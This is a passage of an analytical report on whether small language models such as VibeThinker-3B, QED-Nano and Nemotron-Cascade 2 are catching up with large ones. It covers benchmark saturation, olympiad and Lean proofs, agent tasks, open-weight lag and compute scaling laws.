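The extra exam could explain some of the differences, but probably not the one for DeepSeek V3.2. If V3.2 scored 93.1% on the 2025 exam, an average of 84.6% would mean it scored only 76% on the 2024 exam, below the 79.8% that DeepSeek's older R1 scored in the company's own tests. A different answer limit or a different way of running the model seems more likely.

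Such differences are far larger than the 0.1-point gap on AIME 2026. In the Vals AI set-up, VibeThinker-3B might beat DeepSeek V3.2 comfortably, or its score might drop as much as DeepSeek's did. VibeThinker-3B's developers chose the test settings for their model, and a careful outsider might not reach the same score.

MathArena is well placed to check the reported scores. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), its staff try to reproduce a developer's scores before publishing their own, and hold back results until they have explained any discrepancy. The paper came out in May 2026, a month before VibeThinker-3B, and Vals AI had already stopped testing new models on the AIME. No independent retest of VibeThinker-3B seems to have appeared since. One would be easy to run, because the model fits on a single graphics card and the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* is a ready-made test that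 reports the standard error along with the score.

### When every leading model scores above 90%

Vals AI dropped the AIME because its scores had saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. By April 2026, 27 entries in Vals AI's table were above 90%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 98.1%. LLM Reference's *AIME 2026*, an online list of 35 models' scores on the 2026 exam, has a top score of 99.2%, with no record of the test set-up behind it.

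A simple model from item response theory, the statistics of exam questions, shows how a high average can hide a difference in ability. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses a method of this kind to estimate scores for tests that a model hasn't taken. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Two models with abilities of 3 and 4 would score 95% and 98% on problems of difficulty 0, a gap of 3 points. On problems of difficulty 4, they would score 27% and 50%, a gap of 23 points.

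Seven of the models that Xu and colleagues compare, including VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2, score between 93.2% and 95.8% on AIME 2026. On the harder IMO-AnswerBench, they score between 75.6% and 83.8%, and VibeThinker-3B has the second-lowest score. The AIME result therefore supports the claim that a 3-billion-parameter model can solve almost all problems of that difficulty, but not that it is as good at mathematics as the other six. The next section shows that the gap can reappear on harder tasks.

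Noise is also a bigger problem when scores are near the ceiling. A tester would need about 190 problems, more than six years of AIME exams, to distinguish a model that solves 94% of problems from one that solves 98%, assuming one attempt at each problem and a gap of two standard errors. Repeated attempts and a problem-by-problem comparison would reduce that number, but the two models would still be hard to tell apart with one year's exams.

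### Fresh programming problems

The best evidence against contamination comes from programming. Xu and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B on eight contests that LeetCode, a programming practice site, held between April 25 and May 31, 2026. Each contest had four problems, and the model made four independent attempts at each problem. In each attempt, it wrote a Python program that had to pass all of the site's hidden tests on the first submission.

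VibeThinker-3B passed 123 of 128 times (96.1%), compared with 122 for GPT-5.2, 124 for Gemini 3 Flash and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The problems were only weeks old when the report appeared, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them, and its programming ability, at least, seems to be real.

However, the 128 attempts cover only 32 problems. The standard error is 1.7 points if all the attempts are independent, but 3.4 if each problem is either always solved or never solved. Four of the five failures came in one contest, where seven of the other models also passed exactly 12 of 16 attempts, probably because none of these models could solve one hard problem. This test has a ceiling too, with the top five models scoring between 95% and 100%.

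The comparison with weaker scores in the table needs more caution. GLM-5 beats VibeThinker-3B by 5 points on LiveCodeBench v6 but trails it by almost 20 on LeetCode. In the last contest, Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 9 of 16 times, while VibeThinker-3B passed all 16. The other models' results seem to come from LeetCode's public leaderboard, where they may have had less time to reason or different instructions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that VibeThinker-3B is the better programmer.

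LeetCode also doesn't test competition mathematics or proofs, and many of its problems combine familiar techniques that a model can learn from older contests. VibeThinker-3B's developers used much the same training for coding and mathematics, so its success on LeetCode makes it more plausible that its mathematics scores are also genuine, but doesn't rule out a leak of the AIME problems. The 2027 AIME will be a cleaner test. It will be the first since the model's release, so the version people can already download can't have been trained on its problems.

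## Whether small models also catch up outside competition mathematics

VibeThinker-3B did well on new programming contests, but these resemble mathematics contests. In both, the problems are short, a program can mark the answers, and years of similar problems are available online for practice. Contest mathematics also needs little specialized knowledge. Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026), in *Riemann-Bench*, point out that the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) deliberately covers only algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and leaves out even calculus. The practice material is vast, and Nvidia trained one small model on 4.4 million solutions to contest problems, all written by larger models.

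Other tasks lack one or more of these advantages, so they help to show which ones small models depend on.

### Writing proofs

A grader has to read a proof, because it has no single answer to compare with a key. Without special training, small models do much worse on proofs than on final answers. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, scores 55.8% on IMO-AnswerBench but earns only 20.4% of the marks on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad problems that require full proofs. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found circular arguments and unjustified simplifications in many of the model's proofs, and trained it to write better ones.

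They first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model built for olympiad proofs. They then used reinforcement learning, with a marking scheme in place of an answer key. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point scheme for each problem, with credit for intermediate results and deductions for likely mistakes, and GPT-OSS-20B marked every attempt by it. They also trained their model to continue from a summary of its earlier work, so that it could later spend far longer on a problem than any single training attempt allowed.

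The finished model, QED-Nano, can also search. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes the procedure. The model writes a pool of proofs, then replaces the pool several times with new proofs, each merging a few old ones picked at random. Finally, it compares the proofs in pairs and keeps the better of each pair until one remains.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
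|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitating the large model | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning (QED-Nano) | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| QED-Nano with search | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1% | 47.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7% | 66.7% | 83.2% |

With search, QED-Nano scores about the same as its teacher, DeepSeek-Math-V2, on all three benchmarks. But the search uses about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt. By the 2N formula, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. DeepSeek-Math-V2 has 37 billion active parameters, so it needs 9.5 × 10¹⁵ operations to write a proof of 128,000 tokens, the limit Qu and colleagues set when they used it to generate training data. If the same limit applied in the test, QED-Nano used at least 1.7 times as much compute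 as DeepSeek-Math-V2.

The large model can also use search. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 80.2% on IMO-ProofBench for DeepSeek-Math-V2, using DeepSeek's own search procedure and human graders. Its 23-point lead over QED-Nano is large enough to matter, but the comparison is rough because the graders differ.

QED-Nano's training also supports the view that small models draw on the training of large ones. On IMO-ProofBench, imitating its teacher model raised the score by 19 points, and reinforcement learning added half a point. On ProofBench, however, reinforcement learning contributed nearly half of the total gain. The reinforcement learning also relied on larger models, because Gemini wrote the marking schemes and a 20-billion-parameter model applied them.

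Gemini 3 Pro graded the results in the table, which raises the question of whether QED-Nano learned to write proofs that satisfy an automated grader without being correct. An experienced human grader read a sample of the proofs and mostly agreed with Gemini's grades. They disagreed sharply on only one proof, a solution to Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO that relied on heavy computation. The human grader found an algebraic error in it and too many gaps for a rigorous proof.

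### Small models at the Mathematical Olympiad

Nemotron-Cascade 2, the Nvidia model trained on 4.4 million contest solutions, scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems, with full marks on the first five and no points on the sixth and last. Google's Gemini Deep Think had won an official gold medal with the same total.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. It therefore needs about ten times as much memory as VibeThinker-3B to store its parameters, but does about the same amount of arithmetic per token.

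In the first round of its search, the model wrote 128 proofs for each problem and checked every proof 64 times. This took 8,320 calls per problem, each with a limit of 256,000 tokens. The model then used its own criticisms to revise the best 32 proofs, and could repeat this for up to eight rounds.

The result wasn't official. A co-author who had won an IMO gold medal in 2015 marked most of the proofs, and a language model marked the proof for Problem 2 because its long coordinate calculations were hard for a person to verify. The problems had also been public for eight months when the report came out.

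The 2026 IMO gives a fresher comparison. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, from a company that makes a coding agent, compares eight models on its problems. These are four of them:

| Model | Parameters (active) | Score out of 42 | Price of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | 41 | $17.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 30 | $0.12 |
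| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 35 billion (3 billion) | 16 | $0.23 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash is cheap but not small, with about 95 times as many parameters as VibeThinker-3B. The much smaller Qwen model completely solved only the first problem and earned 9 of the 35 points available on the others. Its total matched the median human contestant's, and running it cost nearly twice as much as running DeepSeek.

Cline gave each model several attempts and kept its best score on each problem, with language models doing the grading. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, and nine of its points were partial credit on three problems. An official grader could easily have scored it below the cutoff.

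Nvidia's official entry that year shows that model graders can score proofs too high. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used three versions of a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. The versions wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round. Two of them each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were favorable. Both this internal check and a separate jury of models gave the final entry roughly 32 points. The official graders gave it 30, because they awarded only one point each for Problems 3 and 6.

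The whole run on six problems took 2.31 billion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations by the 2N formula. That is nearly a quarter of the compute needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens. After the deadline, another 610 million tokens produced a better proof of Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points, but no improvement on Problem 3. Moshkov and colleagues also found that doubling one version's attempts added little, while a second version with different training solved problems the first could not. This fits the view that more inference compute needs to be paired with better training.

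### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This removes the grading problem. It also makes pass@k a fair score, because the checker can identify a correct proof among any number of wrong ones.

Small models do very well at proving theorems as long as the problems come from contests. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that proved 86.1% of the theorems in MiniF2F, a set of 244 high-school contest problems, within 32 attempts each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, proved 82.4%, or about nine fewer problems. Leang and colleagues also altered the statements to test for memorization. All the models they tested lost some accuracy, but the small one still proved 83.2%.

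Larger models had again helped write the training data. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B supplied proofs, and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote simpler variants of problems on which proof attempts had failed. But in the last stage the small model trained on its own proofs, because learning from a 32-billion-parameter model had been unstable.

The open provers fall far behind on harder contest problems. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates. Leang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model solved 93 of them (14%) with up to 2,048 attempts per problem, the best result for an open model in their comparison. The company Logical Intelligence reports 99.4% for its proprietary prover. That system's size and computing budget may differ greatly from those of the open models, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

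*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) tests models on proofs from outside competitions that can still be checked perfectly. Mathematicians who formalize a theory in Lean write "sorry" wherever a proof is still missing. Letson and colleagues collected 1,000 of these gaps from 78 real projects and asked models to fill them.

| Prover | Gaps filled |
|---|---|
| Lean's built-in automation, without a language model | 8.4% |
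| Kimina Prover, 8 billion parameters, 32 attempts | 7.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters, 32 attempts | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 32 attempts | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 32 attempts | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with error messages and a search tool | 30.3% |

The 8-billion-parameter prover filled fewer gaps than Lean's own automation. On MiniF2F, a Kimina model of the same size had proved 77.9% of the theorems and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B 88.1%.

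One gap, from a project on Brownian motion, required showing that if a random path is continuous from the right and has limits from the left, the same is true of the square of its size. Goedel-Prover-V2 sketched a proof but wrote "sorry" at every step. Gemini 3 Flash, given only Lean's error messages, worked from the project's definition of the property and proved its two parts directly.

Such failures may have causes other than model size. Both specialized provers had trained mainly on contest problems, on older versions of Lean, and on whole theorems instead of gaps inside them. They also got no error messages in this test. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 15.4% to 27.1% when it got error messages, even though it made at most 16 attempts instead of 32, so the small provers might improve with them too.

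### Research mathematics

Research problems combine long arguments with specialized theory. Garre and colleagues collected 25 of them, each with a single answer that a program can check. The problems typically took their authors weeks to solve, and two other experts independently solved each one to confirm the answer. The models could run code and search the web, and had 100 attempts at each problem.

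In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the 25 research mathematics problems, at 6%, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 3%. VibeThinker-3B matched DeepSeek V3.2 on the AIME, but even a genuine tie there doesn't show how well it would do at research mathematics. Twenty-five problems are too few to rank the three larger models reliably, though all three clearly scored far lower than on the AIME.

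Garre and colleagues describe in detail one failure on a problem that asked for the number of certain algebraic structures built from infinite series. The model mistook the setting for another theory, invented a classification theorem and a reference for it, and arrived at 2²⁹⁹. The final answer was easy to check against an answer key, but the model didn't have one when it answered. It also lacked a working knowledge of the theory, and access to web search didn't prevent the mistake.

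Those scores soon no longer showed what the best systems could do. According to Cline, models can now solve many of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Garre and colleagues mention a Google system that had reached 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark on which the best models had once solved under 2% of all problems. Garre and colleagues tested no small models, and none seems to have done anything comparable.

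Knowledge of the literature seems to be a large part of what the leading models bring to research. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that models in an expert-graded test of research-level proofs were particularly good at finding obscure references. This favors large models, which remember more facts, unless a small model can search the literature equally well. The test also shows how hard such proofs are to check. Paid experts spent two days at Harvard grading the answers, and some verdicts were still close calls.

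### Long tasks with tools

Software tasks are often easy to check, because tests show whether a program works. But they can take hundreds of steps, and the model has to find its way around files it has never seen. Yang and colleagues compare three Nvidia and Alibaba models from early 2026 on both kinds of task:

| Benchmark | Nemotron-Cascade 2 (30 billion, 3 billion active) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (35 billion, 3 billion active) | Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion, 12 billion active) |
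|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 90.9% | 91.1% | 89.8% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 79.3% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 79.8% | 85.3% | 83.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 50.2% | 69.2% | 60.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 21.1% | 40.5% | 31.0% |
| tau2-bench (customer service with tools) | 58.9% | 81.2% | 61.2% |

Nemotron-Cascade 2 is as good as the others in mathematics but clearly worse at using tools, so judging it by its olympiad medal would mean badly overestimating it as a programmer's assistant. In this range of sizes, training matters more than parameter count. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is nearly the same size as Nemotron-Cascade 2 but beats it by 19 points on SWE-bench Verified, and it also beats the 120-billion-parameter model on all three agent tests.

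Nvidia built Nemotron-Cascade 2 from the same pretrained base as an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Nano, which scored 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 8.5% on Terminal-Bench. Nemotron-Cascade 2's better post-training added 11 and 13 points to those scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that closing the rest of the gap to Qwen will take both more knowledge in pretraining and more reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

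A comparison with the largest models is harder, because the scores come from different testers. According to the website Brain Drip, Claude Opus 4.5 led SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 with 80.9%, and GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, scored 77.8%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is about 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 and 9 behind GLM-5 on this benchmark, while on AIME 2026 it trails GLM-5 by about 5 points. The wider gap in software is consistent with small models doing best in mathematics, but part of the difference is due to a ceiling effect on the AIME, where high scores leave less room for a gap.

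Tool use can't in itself be what holds small models back. In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion active parameters (30 billion in total) to run Python code while solving contest problems. It made about 27 calls per attempt on hard problems during training, and it scored 86.4% on AIME 2025. But a Python interpreter only runs the code the model gives it, whereas in a software project the model must read and remember much of the code other people wrote. Nemotron-Cascade 2 is also weak on long texts. It scored 39.1% on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, while the other two models scored over 58%.

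### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models are ones anyone can download, and the best of them are very large. Amazon Ergo, the leading American one, has 1.1 trillion parameters. How quickly open-weight models catch up with proprietary ones therefore doesn't show whether small models are catching up, though people often cite it as evidence that they are.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind proprietary ones on December 3, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

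The method counts only public releases, so the true lag behind the laboratories' best internal models is probably longer. The lag also grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

Other measurements give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months on METR's long tasks, which METR rates by how long they take a person. At the rate proprietary models are improving, that lag means proprietary models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the best proprietary model completes half of all 12-hour tasks, the best open model would complete half of those that take about seven hours.

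*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag the frontier by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose problems developers can't see. Competition problems are public, so scores on them may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

These figures all describe the best open-weight model of any size. No small open model leads these general indexes, so small models must be at least as far behind on them.

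### Knowledge or checking

The results so far can help decide between two explanations of where small models catch up. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning fits in a small model but broad knowledge does not. The other explanation is that small models catch up wherever answers are easy to check, because developers can then generate unlimited training data and search for right answers.

Contest mathematics needs little knowledge and is also easy to check, so results there can't show which of the two explains why small models catch up. Olympiad proofs in ordinary language are hard to check but need little specialized knowledge, and a 4-billion-parameter model came close to its 685-billion-parameter teacher on them. Gaps in real Lean projects are easy to check but require knowledge of a large library and of each project's definitions, and an 8-billion-parameter prover did worse on them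 than simple automation. Both results favor the knowledge explanation.

The support is moderate, because neither comparison isolates the effect of knowledge. QED-Nano needed a great deal of search to match a single attempt by its teacher. The provers' trouble with Lean projects may come as much from outdated training data as from limited capacity to store knowledge. More parameters wouldn't correct what a model learned from an old version of a library.

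Checking matters mainly during training. QED-Nano could be trained with reinforcement learning only because larger models wrote marking schemes and applied them to every attempt. When a research proof takes experts days to judge, they can't mark millions of attempts by hand, so small models have less to learn from. This also slows down large models, but they start with more knowledge from pretraining.

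Neither explanation accounts for the 19-point gap between Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified. The two models have about the same capacity for knowledge, and the same kind of software tests could check their work. Their developers trained them differently, and someone comparing one small model with one large one can easily mistake a difference in training for an effect of size.

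## Whether capability still follows parameter count and training compute

Studies of dozens or hundreds of models reduce that risk, because differences in training partly average out. They test three claims. The first is that capability follows parameter count across all models, whatever their age. The second is that it follows training compute, but only among models of about the same age. The third is that it follows all the compute behind a model, including the compute used for its teachers and its training data.

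The choice of measure changes how surprising VibeThinker-3B's tie with DeepSeek V3.2 on the AIME looks:

| Measure | DeepSeek V3.2 relative to VibeThinker-3B |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 224 times |
| Parameters active on each token | about 12 times |
| Pretraining compute | about 10 times |
| All compute, including teachers | about equal |

Only the first row is firm, because the others depend on the assumptions that DeepSeek V3.2 resembles DeepSeek-V3-Base, that VibeThinker-3B's base model saw 18 trillion tokens, and that its unnamed teachers took about as much compute to train as R1.

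### Parameter count across all models

Parameter count was already a poor guide before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how fast the link was weakening. They define a model's capability density as

$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{N}$$

where N is its actual number of parameters and N̂ is the number that a reference model would need for the same benchmark scores. If a 4-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

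Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models and fitted one curve from parameters and data to loss on the benchmark answers, and another from that loss to benchmark score. They then used both curves in reverse to estimate N̂ from each model's score. Across 29 open base models, which had not been through post-training, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The version published in a journal in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls elevenfold in a year.

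Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density mainly to more and better training data. Meta trained the first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the Chinchilla law, with the corrected constants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as an 18-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion. The extra text makes up for slightly more than a halving in size. But density rose more than thirtyfold, from below 0.1 for the first Llama to about 3 for the best models of 2024. If the Chinchilla law is reasonably accurate here, most of that rise must have come from better data, other improvements in training, or flaws in the measurement.

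The density estimates have several possible flaws. The largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so the estimates rely on extending the curve far beyond that size. Xiao and colleagues warn that some developers put material resembling the tests into pretraining, which would inflate measured density. MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the two densest models they name, also comes from their own group.

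Mixtures of experts also weakened the link between capability and parameter count, because they have both a total and an active parameter count. Which count matters depends on the task. Among the mixtures of experts that Li tested on obscure facts, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. More generally, Epoch AI notes that these models perform better than dense models with the same number of active parameters but worse than dense models with the same total.

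The densing law also underestimates how quickly models have shrunk for competition mathematics and overestimates it for factual recall. VibeThinker-3B tied with DeepSeek V3.2, a model 224 times its size, on the AIME less than a year after the larger model's release. At the law's rate, that reduction in size should take 27 months, or 13 if only active parameters are counted. On obscure facts, Li found almost no improvement over time among models of a fixed size. Parameter count still predicts factual recall so well that Li uses recall to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. On open models of known size, the estimate is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and its 90% range extends about threefold in either direction.

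So the claim that capability follows parameter count across all models holds for stored facts and fails for competition mathematics.

### Training compute among models of the same date

Denain found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ operations did little better than chance on GPQA-Diamond. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. VibeThinker-3B, with perhaps a tenth of DeepSeek V3.2's pretraining compute, trails it by 12 points on the same test. This agreement with the trend is partly luck, since the trend comes from older models and VibeThinker-3B's developers concentrated on mathematics and code. Still, a gap of that size in science is unsurprising for a tenfold difference in compute, but the lack of such a gap on the AIME needs explaining.

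A larger study separates compute from release date and developer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. With y as a model's score after a correction for guessing, and C as its training compute, they fitted

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+0.79\,\log_{10}C+\text{period}+\text{developer}+\varepsilon$$

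The period term covers progress that all developers share, the developer term covers each company's own advantage, and ε covers the rest. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2, so a model that gets 50% of answers right would rise to 69%.

Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. One reason is that most of the models are versions of 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues generally gave each version its base model's compute, so compute can't explain why one version scores higher than another version of the same base model. But even among the major developers, after adjusting for company and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. On the hardest level of MATH, the factor was 186. A small model that scores far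 above the trend is therefore less unusual in mathematics than on a broad exam.

At the frontier, compute mattered much more. The best model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 30.2% early in the period (Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% at the end (GPT-4.5), a rise of 2.5 in the formula's units. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to a 5,000-fold increase in compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the developer, and subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute.

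The 5,000-fold figure is doubtful. It relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's assumptions about the run's chips and duration imply between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. With those figures, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to between 1.7 and 2.2, and at least half of GPT-4.5's apparent shortfall disappears. Compute remains the largest factor with either estimate, and it also did when Mertens and colleagues removed all the models whose compute figures came from the same outside source.

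*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives better algorithms a larger role. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. This means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no change to a fiftyfold fall.

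Part of the disagreement must come from reasoning models, which Ho and colleagues included. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them as a check, frontier progress depended less on compute. Release dates also matter. By the sixfold estimate, a 2026 model would match a 2024 model with about a thirty-sixth of the compute, so comparing models across the two years can make compute look almost irrelevant.

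Training compute is therefore still a good guide to which developers lead at a given date, but not to how well a particular small model will do, especially in mathematics.

### All the compute behind a model

Some models may beat the compute trend because they were distilled from other models. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress, because compute used outside the final training run could distort it. Mertens and colleagues included them, and their main example of rising efficiency is a distilled model, Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Google's Flan-UL2 took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations to pass 15% on MMLU-Pro, and Minitron 4B later passed it with a fiftieth as many.

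But Nvidia makes its Minitron models by pruning larger models and then distilling from them. Xiao and colleagues list one that came from Llama 3.1 8B. If training the parent model took as much compute as Llama 3 8B, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations, the total compute used to produce Minitron 4B was nearly six times Flan-UL2's. The fiftyfold saving therefore doesn't show that a model trained from scratch could have reached that score with so little compute.

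Training data written by larger models may also explain some of the differences in efficiency between companies. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and Mertens and colleagues list teacher models and high-quality datasets among the possible sources of such an advantage. If larger models wrote some of Microsoft's data, part of its apparent efficiency comes from compute that the study didn't count.

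Adding the teacher's compute to the student's, however, overstates the student's effective compute. Counted this way, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has about twice the compute of R1, yet it scored about seven points lower on AIME 2024. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that most of the pruned or distilled models they checked had a lower density than the originals. A student benefits from its teacher's compute, but it seems to gain less from each unit of that compute than from each unit of its own.

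A better test would estimate separate effects for a model's own compute and its teachers'. That requires developers to name their teachers.

### Matching last year's frontier and matching today's

People often cite small models that match a famous large one as evidence that scale no longer matters. Usually the large model is an old one. Epoch AI, in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), measured how old. It estimated the largest model that fits on a single gaming graphics card with its parameters stored at 4 bits each. The limit was 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090. It then fitted one trend line to the best open models within the limit and another to the best models of any size, and took the average distance between the lines:

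| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (votes by users) | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on the measure that uses people's preferences instead of fixed questions. That fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in ordinary use than on benchmarks. The size limit is also generous, because it assumes texts of only 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache would then use about 15 GiB, which would leave room for about 25 billion parameters on the newer card.

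Two models from the South Korean company LG show how much the choice of rival matters. These are GPQA-Diamond scores from Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Score | Earlier leading model with a similar score | Leading model of the same month |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Deep 7.8B, March 2025 | 62.6% | o1-mini, September 2024: 62% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 84% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 | 74% | o1, December 2024: 75% | Grok 4: 87% |

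In July 2025, a model that could run on a gaming graphics card caught up with o1, but it got twice as many questions wrong as Grok 4, which had come out six days earlier.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, while models without reasoning have risen by 6. A seven-month lag equals about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

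Models for personal computers have kept improving since Epoch AI's data ended in August 2025. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the score of the best open model for a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in 24 months. But one of the laptop models it compares takes up about 110 GB, so this progress isn't limited to small models.

### Whether large budgets keep their lead

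Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small budgets will eventually catch up even if the largest ones keep growing exponentially. They use a version of the Chinchilla law in which loss depends only on training compute C:

$$L(C)=1.7+1070\,C^{-0.155}$$

A "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every training run, which at first buys 10²⁰ operations. Better chips multiply what that money buys by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms by 2.8. A leading developer starts from the same point and benefits equally from both, but also spends 3.57 times as much each year. Their formula gives these gaps in loss:

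| Years | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The lead peaks after about 3.3 years. After that, the meek developer's loss falls faster, because the leader's loss is already close to the floor of 1.7 and more compute hardly lowers it. No company could spend the budget in the last row, which is about the size of the world economy. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap changed little if the leader's spending stopped growing after five years.

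Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best. But when they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, and they call the data inconclusive.

Gundlach and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to their argument, which is that a tiny difference in average loss can matter greatly. Learning arithmetic, for example, barely changes the average because only a small share of text involves it. They are also unsure whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning and self-generated data, the methods behind the small models' mathematics scores, since models trained that way are no longer just learning to predict human text.

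Long solutions add to the problem. A follow-up from the same group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, approximates the chance of getting a whole answer right as

$$P=e^{-LT}$$

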